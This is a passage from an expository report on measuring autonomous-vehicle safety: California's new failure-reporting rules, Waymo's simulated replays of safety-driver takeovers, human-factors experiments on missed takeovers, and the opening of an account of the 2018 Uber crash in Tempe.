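When there is no safety driver, companies report immobilizations instead. A car is immobilized when it stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Companies must also report hard braking, collisions and mileage. Some of the new requirements still apply after a car enters commercial service, which closes one of the largest gaps in the old record.

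The failure reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect. If that period began on April 28, it ended on August 26, 2026. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so neither kind of report seems to cover companies' testing in the nearly nine months between.

The department has also been inconsistent about which cars the new reports cover. It told Volkswagen that failure reports were for Level 3 systems and immobilization reports for Levels 4 and 5. But the text of the rule applies to every company with a permit to test with a safety driver, including those testing Level 4 cars.

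### When nothing has malfunctioned

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a cyclist at dusk. Its sensors and computers are working normally, but the software recognizes the cyclist too late for ordinary braking to prevent a collision. The safety driver brakes hard and nobody is hurt. A few seconds later, the car could drive on without trouble. This kind of late recognition matters when a company wants to remove the driver, but it isn't clear that the company has to report it.

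The table compares the old wording, read strictly, with the 2025 draft and the adopted rule.

| Reason for the takeover | Old rule | 2025 draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross | No | Yes | No |
| A sensor fails and the car can't drive reliably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The software recognizes a cyclist too late | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| The software turns left into a gap that is too small | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
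| A planned test ends | No | No | No |

There is a good case that late recognition counts, because detecting and classifying objects is part of the driving task as the state defines it, and a car that notices a cyclist too late has done that part badly. The California DMV also refused several requests to narrow the definition. Waymo wanted to report only failures likely to end the trip immediately, and the department answered that this would leave out other conditions relevant to safety. Nuro, another developer, wanted to report only unexpected failures. The department replied that companies would then draw subjective distinctions and could omit hazardous events with foreseeable causes.

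A company can argue that late recognition is not a "malfunction" if the software did what its engineers built it to do, even if that was not good enough. It can also argue that a two-second lapse does not prevent the car from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, told the department that the definition was vague and might recreate disengagement reporting or even expand it. The department kept the definition and said that it wanted reports of objective, safety-critical events rather than "subjective driver actions". A takeover for late recognition often begins with a driver's subjective judgment that the car should have braked already.

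The wider reading better fits the department's stated purpose of learning about actual performance problems. But the department's answers to Waymo, Nuro and Kodiak do not settle whether poor judgment by working software counts as a malfunction, and a company could defend either reading.

The choice could change the numbers a great deal. In the earlier example, 99 of the cautious drivers' takeovers prevented a collision. Suppose 20 of those followed a malfunction, the other 79 followed late recognition or a bad decision by the software, and none of the precautionary takeovers followed a malfunction.

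| Per million miles | Original software | Software ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| All takeovers | 6,099 | about 6,010 |
| Reports under the wider reading | 99 | about 10 |
| Reports under the narrower reading | 20 | about 2 |
| Collisions without a safety driver | 100 | 10 |

Under the wider reading, the new measure would be much better than the old one, because it would come close to the car's risk without a human driver and would clearly show that the software had improved. Under the narrower reading, it would also show the improvement but would understate the risk by a factor of five. If the engineers fixed only the malfunctions, the narrower count would fall to zero, even though the car would still have 80 collisions per million miles without a driver.

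Real reports will be less clear-cut, because some malfunctions are harmless. For example, the failed internal checks that Brad Templeton described may count as failures under the new rule even when they involve no danger. Missed takeovers don't count under either reading, because the rule covers only cases in which the safety driver acted. A missed takeover that ends in a collision will appear in the collision reports.

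### Who decides what counts

The company decides which takeovers followed a failure. Each month's report is due around the middle of the next month, so engineers have only about two weeks to find out what went wrong in a takeover on March 31.

Companies have less freedom over failures that turned out to be harmless. The California DMV's text requires them to report every relevant failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened. A company can't omit a failed sensor because the car would have missed the pedestrian anyway. But the requirement only helps once the company has accepted that there was a failure.

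The same is true of the department's power to ask for more information about a reported failure. It can request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event, along with camera footage and the system's braking and steering commands. An engineer could often use this material to see whether the software had recognized a cyclist late. But if the company has classified the takeover as something other than a failure, the department has no entry to ask about. It can separately demand information about an incident, but only after hearing about it from someone.

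Companies have some reason to prefer the narrower reading. According to the California DMV, a company that wants to expand its driverless testing, for example to new areas or higher speeds, must submit its relevant failures from the previous year. A company that includes late recognition will submit a longer list than a competitor that doesn't. The department can punish companies for misleading information, but a report that follows a plausible reading of an unclear definition would be hard to call misleading.

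A few decisions of this kind could matter because disengagement counts may be small. The California DMV requires only 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before an ordinary-sized car can begin driverless testing. At Waymo's 2019 rate, a company would have reported about four disengagements over that distance under the old rule.

Outsiders may find it difficult to check any of this. San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies asked the California DMV to keep making its data on road events available for independent research. The DMV replied that it might publish aggregate figures, but that releasing raw reports could expose trade secrets and sensitive safety information. Khan and colleagues had access to the companies' explanations of individual events, which allowed them to find that many drivers disengaged out of caution. If the state publishes only totals, researchers won't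 be able to tell whether a company with few failures has a reliable car or a narrow definition of failure.

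## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

After a takeover, the company has a recording of the car's speed and position, its sensor data and the movements of everyone nearby. Engineers can use it to simulate what would have happened in the next few seconds if the driver had not taken over. Waymo's 2020 Phoenix study, by Schwall and colleagues, explains the method in detail and lists every contact the simulations predicted.

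### From takeover to simulated contact

In the crosswalk example, the test car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. To replay this, engineers load the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulator runs the driving software and calculates the path the car would have taken, which shows the car continuing to slow down.

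Schwall and colleagues ran the software version that was in the car at the time, so their figures describe the software of 2019. Results from the latest version would have looked too good because engineers had already used these same takeovers to improve it.

The next step compares the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, there is no simulated contact. An overlap shows only that a collision was possible, because the other road users were responding to what the safety driver did. In the recording, the driver behind the test car had no need to brake because the test car sped up again. If the simulated car slows while the car behind keeps its recorded speed, the two will overlap, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

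When there is an overlap, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the other person's recorded path. Once events depart from what the modeled person expected, they react after a response time, and they can brake or swerve only as hard as real people do. Waymo has different models for different road users, including pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of heavy trucks. It calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

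If the car still touches someone or something in the simulation, analysts grade the severity by what it hit, the impact speed and the angle. The grades come from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They run from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

### What the replays found in Phoenix

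Over the study's 6.1 million supervised miles and 65,000 driverless miles, Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. They list 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

The cars had 20 actual contacts. In two of them, the safety driver had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat harder impact without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues listed those two by their simulated outcome. One of the other 18 involved a driverless car, so 19 of the actual contacts happened with a safety driver on board. If the simulations are right, takeovers prevented another 27 contacts.

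| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the back of Waymo's car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. When vehicles are crossing or turning, a driver who sees the other vehicle coming can brake early or wait, and all but one of the collisions of this kind happened only in simulation. Counting only the actual collisions would therefore make being rear-ended look like the car's main problem.

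The simulated contacts were also more severe. Thirteen of the 29 reached S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts. None reached S2, but Schwall and colleagues warn that 6.1 million miles is too little to estimate how often collisions that serious would happen. Even with none over that distance, the true rate could be as high as about one every 2 million miles.

### The eight most severe events

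Eight events set off an airbag in at least one vehicle or, according to the simulation, would have. Three of these were real crashes. One driver ran into the back of a driverless Waymo car that was gradually slowing. Another, doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone, hit the back of a car traveling at the speed limit. A third ran a red light at 36 mph and collided with a Waymo car that had a green light.

The other five happened in simulation:

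- Late at night, a vehicle came toward the Waymo car in the wrong lane. The simulated car braked to a complete stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The analysts assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved.
- A tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The simulated car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the collision.
- In two cases, a vehicle pulled out of a commercial driveway from behind something that blocked the view. The simulated car slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve in one case, but had almost no time to slow in the other.
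- A vehicle turned left across the path of a Waymo car that had the right of way. The simulated car slowed by 12 mph before impact. This was the most severe of the 47 events and came close to S2.

In all eight, the other driver broke a rule of the road. Schwall and colleagues write that nearly all 47 events involved a violation or mistake by someone else. At the time of the release, however, Matthew Schwall attributed errors or violations to other road users in all 47, according to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*.

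The more cautious wording fits the cases better. In four simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulation the car turned and the two vehicles collided. In the three contacts with pedestrians and cyclists, the car had stopped in a way they may not have expected.

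A collision may be avoidable even when the other driver is clearly at fault. In 27 of these events, the safety driver avoided contact. The Daily Herald notes that the safety drivers were better than the software at anticipating danger. An ordinary driver, who also has to steer and navigate, might not have avoided these collisions. But all 27 should count toward the risk of running the cars without supervision, whoever was to blame.

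The commentary *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* estimates that a good human driver would have about 40 to 60 events over the same distance, most of them small dings. Waymo's 47 events fall within that range. The commentary still judges the car significantly superior to a human because it finds that none of the events were the car's fault. That conclusion would be much weaker if the car were partly at fault in some of the right-turn collisions.

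### Comparing disengagements with contacts

Schwall and colleagues do not give the number of disengagements, but their results set a minimum. They found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, so the 29 that did lead to contact were less than 0.1% of the total. That means there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. In California, under the state's narrower definition, Waymo reported about one every 13,000 miles for the same year.

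Adding the 19 real contacts to the 27 prevented ones gives an estimate of the unsupervised risk. The estimate leaves out the driverless contact, which did not happen during the 6.1 million supervised miles.

| | Events | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | more than 29,000 | more than 4,700 |
| Real contacts with a safety driver on board | 19 | 3.1 |
| Contacts that takeovers prevented, according to simulation | 27 | 4.4 |
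| Estimated contacts without a safety driver | 46 | 7.5 |

The disengagement count is more than 600 times the estimated number of contacts that would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. Much of that gap comes from routine disengagements unrelated to safety, so the ratio for safety-related takeovers alone would be far smaller. Counting only the contacts that actually happened gives too low a figure, since the estimate is about two and a half times as high.

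The real record understates contacts that could hurt someone even more. Excluding the driverless car, three actual contacts reached S1, and the simulations raise the number to 16. The record therefore understates these contacts by a factor of three to five, depending on how severe the two relisted contacts were.

The single contact in 65,000 driverless miles is a very weak check on the estimate. It works out to about 15 contacts per million miles, twice the estimated 7.5. But a car with the estimated rate would still have about a 40% chance of at least one contact over that distance.

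A larger check on the simulations came in 2023, when *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) documented 20 real contacts and no reported injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles. That contact rate is nearly three times the rate estimated from the 2019 data, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The software had changed by then and the roads may have been different too, so the comparison can't show that the simulations missed contacts, but it doesn't confirm their accuracy either.

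### Google's first count of simulated contacts

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had already sorted takeovers this way in its first report to California, which covered 2014 to 2015. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, who led engineering on the project. He counted 13 incidents in which the car would have hit something if the safety driver had not stepped in. Two involved traffic cones, and other drivers' reckless behavior caused three.

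Waymo's (2016) report for the following year lists 341 reportable disengagements in 424,331 miles for the earlier period. In about 70 of these, safe operation required the driver to take over, and in the rest the system had detected a failure. The 13 simulated contacts therefore represent almost one in five of the reported takeovers.

In Phoenix, fewer than one in a thousand disengagements led to a simulated contact. Google's share was higher, probably mainly because it had already removed routine disengagements, which according to Waymo numbered in the "many thousands" a year. A company could therefore report that 99.9% of its disengagements were harmless because its car is very safe, or because it counted many routine disengagements, such as those for drivers' rest breaks.

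Simulated contacts per mile are easier to compare. Google's cars had about 31 per million miles, and Waymo's cars in Phoenix had about 5. The software improved during the several years in between, but the roads and the simulator also changed, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the software.

Waymo's 2016 report describes the same kind of replay but doesn't give the number of simulated contacts, so readers can't tell whether the count rose or fell from 13.

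### How much depends on other people's reactions

A small change in the model of the other driver can determine whether the simulation produces a contact. Suppose the test car near the crosswalk would have braked from 25 mph to a stop, slowing by 12 feet per second every second. The following car is 30 feet behind at the same speed, and its driver can slow by 15 feet per second every second. If that driver takes one second to react, the following car stops with between 4 and 5 feet to spare. If the driver takes a second and a half, the following car hits the test car while moving about 10 mph faster.

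Both response times are plausible for a real driver. But the models behind Waymo's published results are deterministic, meaning they always produce the same response to the same situation. With a response time of one second, the replay would show no contact, even if one driver in five would have reacted too late.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can err in either direction. The other person might have avoided a simulated contact by reacting better than the model, or might have been distracted at the wrong moment and collided where the replay showed no contact. They suggest giving each replay a probability of contact instead of a yes or no, but they chose the simpler method for transparency.

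These errors probably don't cancel out, because there are so many more replays without contact. If each of the roughly 29,000 harmless disengagements had a 0.1% chance of ending in contact, there would be another 29 contacts, raising the estimated total without a driver from 46 to 75. A 0.1% chance is far too high for a rest break on an empty road, but it may be too low for a takeover in front of a hesitant cyclist. The published figures don't show how many disengagements were of each kind.

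Waymo limits the problem by simulating only a few seconds. Schwall and colleagues argue that it is feasible to predict how someone will avoid a collision in that time, but hard to predict behavior over long periods. A short simulation can miss later consequences, though. The severity grades cover only the first impact, so if a car is pushed into another lane and hit again, the second impact is left out. In police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, a later impact was worse than the first in only about 1% of all cases and 5% of fatal ones.

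### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

Newer simulators use world models, AI models that learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would pick up next. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced one that generates camera images and data from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Waymo's engineers can use it to test, for example, whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going.

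Waymo explains that when a simulator only reconstructs a recorded scene, the images break down if the simulated route departs too far from the original, because the car's sensors never recorded the view from there. A generative model can fill in the missing parts. The announcement includes many example scenes, but no figures on how often the model predicts the right outcome and no results from replayed takeovers.

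A simulation can look realistic and still differ from what would have happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that a replay has to preserve what really happened in the recorded event. If a car pulled out of a side street a second after the takeover, it should also pull out in the simulation. World models usually receive the recording only up to the moment when the simulated car starts to behave differently, so their input doesn't show the other car pulling out.

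Nobody can record the same moment in real traffic twice with different actions, so Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same events while the test car accelerated, slowed or stopped. They scored two research models on a scale from 0 (leaving out the recorded event) to 1 (reproducing it). The models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers added information from the rest of the recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

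Waymo's 2020 method does better on this point because it starts from the paths that other people took after the takeover. It departs from a recorded path only when there is an overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested only one second of driving and kept everyone else's behavior fixed, reasoning that people need about that long to react. That assumption fails over several seconds, so the simulator again needs a model of human reactions.

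Another problem with world models is that most of their training data contains almost no collisions, partly because the people who record it, including safety drivers, resolve most conflicts in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this affects predictions. Two existing models were given the scene half a second before each of 100 real crashes, together with the path of the car that was filming. They predicted the collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In the other cases, the filming car often slowed down or left its recorded path, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

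The researchers then trained a model on a mix of ordinary driving videos and real accident videos, and it predicted 86% of the crashes. It wrongly predicted collisions in 8% of harmless clips from similar footage, and in no more than 1% of clips from a standard set of routine driving clips.

Even a 1% error rate would be a serious problem for replaying takeovers. Suppose an analyst used this model on 29,000 disengagements, 29 of which would have ended in contact. The model would identify about 25 of the 29, but it would also wrongly predict contact in about 290 others, so the analyst would overstate the number of prevented contacts roughly tenfold.

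These tests show that a simulator can produce convincing scenes of ordinary traffic and still predict crashes incorrectly. They used openly available research models, so Waymo's simulator may not have the same bias.

### Who can check a replay

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* states that any simulation requires validation. Waymo compares its simulator with driving on public roads and checks parts of its models with closed-course tests. These tests can show whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one, but not how a surprised driver behind it would react.

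Outsiders can't rerun the simulations because they would need Waymo's driving software from 2019, the sensor recordings and the models of human behavior, which are proprietary. Schwall and colleagues invited other researchers to study the published events and mileage, which are enough to check the arithmetic. But a researcher who doubts that a following driver would have braked in time can't test a slower response.

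Developers continue to learn from takeovers without publishing how many would have ended in a collision. *DRARL* (2025), for example, uses disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve driving software. It separates out takeovers made for reasons unrelated to the software's driving decisions, and it varies the recorded situations slightly, for instance by making a pedestrian speed up as the car approaches. Its aim is a better driving policy, so it doesn't estimate the whole fleet's collision rate.

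No developer appears to have published a comparable list of replayed takeovers since Waymo's in 2020. Waymo's later figures come from driverless cars, where it can count real contacts. Favaro and colleagues expect a company to rely on supervised driving and simulation mostly before deployment, and less as its driverless miles accumulate. The companies that most need replays therefore have the least real-world evidence for checking their accuracy.

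Such a company could at least test its simulator on stretches of driving where nobody took over. Engineers could start a replay at an arbitrary moment, predict the next few seconds and compare the prediction with the recording. But most of those moments would be uneventful, so even very accurate predictions would be little evidence of how well the simulator predicts the behavior of people who are about to crash.

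## Experiments on whether people take over in time

A takeover count leaves out the dangerous situations in which the safety driver did nothing. To find out how common these missed takeovers are, researchers stage a failure, so they know when someone should have stepped in. Most have done this with ordinary drivers in simulators or on test tracks. The share of people who failed to take over ranged from almost none in some experiments to more than a quarter in others. Much of this difference seems to depend on whether people expected the car to fail.

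### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a closed track. None of them worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel for half an hour while the car steered itself and followed another car at about 43 mph, with almost no errors. Then the car in front swerved around a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

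In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. These drivers got warnings if they looked away for too long, and some also got them if they let go of the wheel. Sixteen read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise. The other 60 had training that included videos and explained that the car would not detect objects on the road.

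| Preparation | Warnings for | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road. They also kept most hands on the wheel in the groups that had to hold it, but nine of those 30 drivers still crashed, seven of them after holding the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

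Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realized too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so those who crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain the crash.

The 28% is a poor estimate of how often safety drivers miss a danger, because there was no other traffic, test leaders were sitting in the car, and some participants thought that hitting the target would probably be harmless. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. People might well brake for a pedestrian in the same position. But the experiment shows that a camera pointed at the driver's eyes can't establish that the driver is ready to take over.

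### Forty minutes of watching

Victor and colleagues tested each driver with one obstacle, so they could not measure how performance changed during a drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. As time passed, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They also found the work demanding and stressful.

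The same researchers later ran a version with 60 licensed drivers, who took part for course credit. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph through fog, and every two or four seconds it passed a car stopped at an intersection. About 5% of the stopped cars stuck out 15 inches into the lane, and the driver had to press a button for each one. Every stopped car was visible for only a third of a second.

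Detection fell mainly between the first and second ten minutes. False alarms fell too, so people were becoming more reluctant to respond, which the threshold model treats as a higher threshold. They were also getting worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which it treats as lower sensitivity. If the same happened to a safety driver during a shift, the driver could take over less often while missing more dangers.

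Participants may have raised their threshold simply because dangerous cars became rarer than in the practice drive, where 10% of the stopped cars had been dangerous. But better software also makes dangerous situations rarer, and safety drivers might raise their thresholds in the same way.

Judging 15 to 30 cars a minute is very different from supervising a real car, where hazards usually develop more slowly and the scene is more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a safety driver's attention declines. But detection in the simulator dropped within 20 minutes, which is a reason to test the industry's suggested schedule of a break every two hours.

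### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the system goes wrong without alerting anyone. Late recognition is often silent, because the software cannot warn the driver about a cyclist it has not yet recognized.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) staged 28 variations of a silent steering failure. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it took a bend at 18 mph. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the car began to drift. Without a response, it would have left the road after about 2 to 20 seconds. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Each completed 192 trials, half of them while also counting letters in an audio recording.

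Participants almost always took over in time, and the car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). When they did not have to count letters, they always took over before the car reached the edge.

The drivers' reaction times depended strongly on how fast the car was drifting. According to the fitted model, they took over after about 1.1 seconds on average when the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds, and after about 2.7 seconds when it would have left in 4.7. They reacted more slowly when the car was drifting more slowly, but still took over with more time to spare. A safety analysis that gives every driver the same reaction time would not capture this pattern.

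Mole and colleagues also estimated that about 61% of the variation in responses was within the same person from trial to trial, and 35% was between people. If safety drivers are similar, a company could reduce the variation between people by selecting its best performers, but even they would sometimes react late. These shares are approximate because the study had so few participants.

The participants knew failures were coming and met one in every 15-second trial. To estimate the effect of surprise, Mole and colleagues added one second to the model's response times, a figure based on earlier research into takeovers after an alert. They then applied the model to cars that stop turning in a bend on a 60-mph rural road or a 70-mph motorway. In both cases, it predicted that more than 75% of failures would end with the car leaving its lane. Nobody has observed this in an experiment, but it shows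 how little time drivers have to take over at those speeds.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) gave 24 participants instructions closer to those a safety driver gets. They told them that the automation was still in development and could cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. In each of eight automated drives in a simulator, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning.

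In half of the drives, the participant and the automation steered together, each feeling the other's force on the wheel. In the other half, control was all-or-nothing, as in an ordinary takeover, and pushing the wheel hard enough switched off the automated steering. People reacted more slowly with all-or-nothing control and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist, as measured by time to collision. The study defined the moment of reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time but not the difference in time to collision. Participants who reacted later also tended to feel more in control, so a company should be careful about relying on its safety drivers' own ratings of how well they are supervising.

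### How fast people react on real roads

The main public figure for test fleets comes from California's early reports, from which researchers calculated that safety drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to respond to a disengagement. This does not include the time they would need to notice that a car still driving itself was making a mistake. No company appears to have published its safety drivers' reaction times to silent failures.

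There is much more data on ordinary drivers who use Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision left, when supervising such a system than when driving themselves. Most were proactive about hazards when they drove manually.

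Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle it was following when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control.

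The danger can keep growing after the log shows that a human is in control. A takeover that comes too late is a missed takeover, even though it is included in the disengagement count. Wang and Zhou's data contain only events in which somebody took over, so we can't use them to work out how often drivers did nothing.

### Safety drivers at work

There is much less evidence on professional safety drivers. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied safety drivers' interventions at Vay, Hans's employer, where people drive cars from remote stations. The 25 remote drivers in the study were gaining experience in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in the car who could override them by steering, braking or accelerating.

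Hans and Adamy analyzed 183 interventions over 14,292 kilometers (about 8,900 miles), or roughly one every 49 miles. They included only interventions that followed a remote driver's mistake, and left out those that followed technical failures or other people's errors.

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience with other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | 22% |
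| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 | 19% |
| Traffic light turning red | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

Vay's safety drivers were supposed to step in when the remote driver broke a traffic rule, departed from an announced maneuver or created a potentially unsafe situation. These instructions cover many mistakes that would not lead to a collision. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't say whether the interventions were necessary, because even after selecting cases with a clear mistake and reviewing the video, they did not know what would have happened without the intervention. They also did not report missed interventions or reaction times.

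Interventions became much less frequent over a remote driver's first 400 kilometers and then leveled off. Hans and Adamy interpret this as learning, which is very plausible for people new to remote driving. But the safety drivers may also have become more willing to wait before intervening as they came to trust a trainee. The study doesn't separate the two explanations, and the same problem arises when a company's takeover rate falls after a software update.

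Vay's safety drivers also had an advantage over those in self-driving cars, because the remote drivers announced what they were about to do. In most of the late-braking cases among the least experienced drivers, the remote driver had already called out the sign or traffic light. A safety driver who has just heard "stop sign" knows what the car should do next, whereas someone supervising software often has to judge from the car's movement whether the software has detected the sign.

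Vay's study shows that professionals intervene in ordinary traffic for reasons similar to those in the companies' guidance, but it can't show whether they would have avoided the garbage bag on Volvo's track. Professionals might do better than Volvo's employees, since training with staged faults teaches them to expect failures, and a second crew member can help watch the road. But they also supervise for hours at a time, week after week, and may see thousands of miles of good driving between serious mistakes, conditions that none of the experiments reproduced.

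### Does better software make supervision worse?

Zhao and colleagues argued that better software probably makes drivers slower to believe that they need to take over. A driver who expects the car to brake may wait until it is too late to stop.

Volvo's drivers described this experience in interviews, after the car had driven almost faultlessly for only half an hour. Mole and colleagues' participants, who had every reason to expect problems, caught almost all of them. Victor and colleagues also cite a review of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields. It found that greater automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

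However, neither experiment compared people supervising a more reliable car with people supervising a less reliable one. The experiments also differed in the kind of failure, the time available and the number of repetitions, so expectations may not explain the whole gap.

Some evidence also suggests that a few more failures would not keep people alert. The 16 Volvo drivers who had read the manual had another failure halfway through the drive, when the car drifted into the next lane, and six did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, about the same share as among the trained drivers. In the experiment with stopped cars, people did worse when cars appeared more often or in less predictable places, which suggests that exhaustion contributed to the decline. A safety driver on a busy street has a lot to watch however good the software is.

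Even if better software makes supervision worse, the public may still be safer during testing, because there are fewer failures to miss. In the earlier example, cautious drivers missed 1% of 100 dangerous situations per million miles, which led to one collision. If the software becomes ten times safer, they can miss up to 10% of the remaining 10 situations before testing becomes more dangerous than it was. If they missed 28%, as on Volvo's track, the supervised collision rate would rise from 1 to 2.8 per million miles despite the safer software. There is no good evidence on what share professional safety drivers would miss.

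### Whether training changes the threshold

Volvo's experiments come closest to a trial of different instructions. Among drivers who faced the garbage bag, 5 of the 16 who had read the manual hit it (31%), compared with 8 of the 30 who had received more detailed training (27%). The difference is small, but the groups were too small to rule out a large benefit from training. The warning systems also differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

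DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable automation failures. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner for those failures than for unpredictable ones. This suggests that knowing a system's limits helps people take over sooner, which supports teaching those limits to safety drivers. But there was no untrained group for comparison, and the predictable failures may have been easier to anticipate even without training.

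None of these experiments directly measured how training changes the takeover threshold, and no published experiment appears to have done so with professional safety drivers. Victor and colleagues recorded whether people hit a real obstacle, but did not test how often they would take over for a harmless one. If training had reduced crashes, it might have done so by making drivers better at recognizing danger, or just quicker to take over when in doubt. The second effect would also increase precautionary takeovers.

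To separate the two, researchers would need to train similar groups of safety drivers differently, then show each group dangerous situations and harmless ones that look similar. Wang and Zhou's work suggests one way to measure how early drivers act. They compared how quickly a car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, with the rate predicted by a model of human braking. The more the actual rate exceeded the prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over. A company could check whether its drivers step in when the excess is smaller after retraining.

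Companies that follow the industry's guidance already stage faults on closed courses as part of training. They could add harmless situations that look like faults and record the drivers' responses to both. The drivers would know they were being tested, so they would probably miss fewer dangers than on an ordinary shift.

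## The Uber crash in Tempe: late recognition and a missed takeover

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), she was the first pedestrian in the world killed by a self-driving car. Experiments with volunteers can't reproduce months of mostly uneventful shifts, but here a professional safety driver missed a danger in real traffic while the car's cameras and sensors were recording.

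The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes to find their causes rather than to assign blame, had the system's logs and video of the safety driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before. The safety driver was looking down for most of that time.

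### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The streetlights were working, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
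| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Car leaves a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
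| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds |
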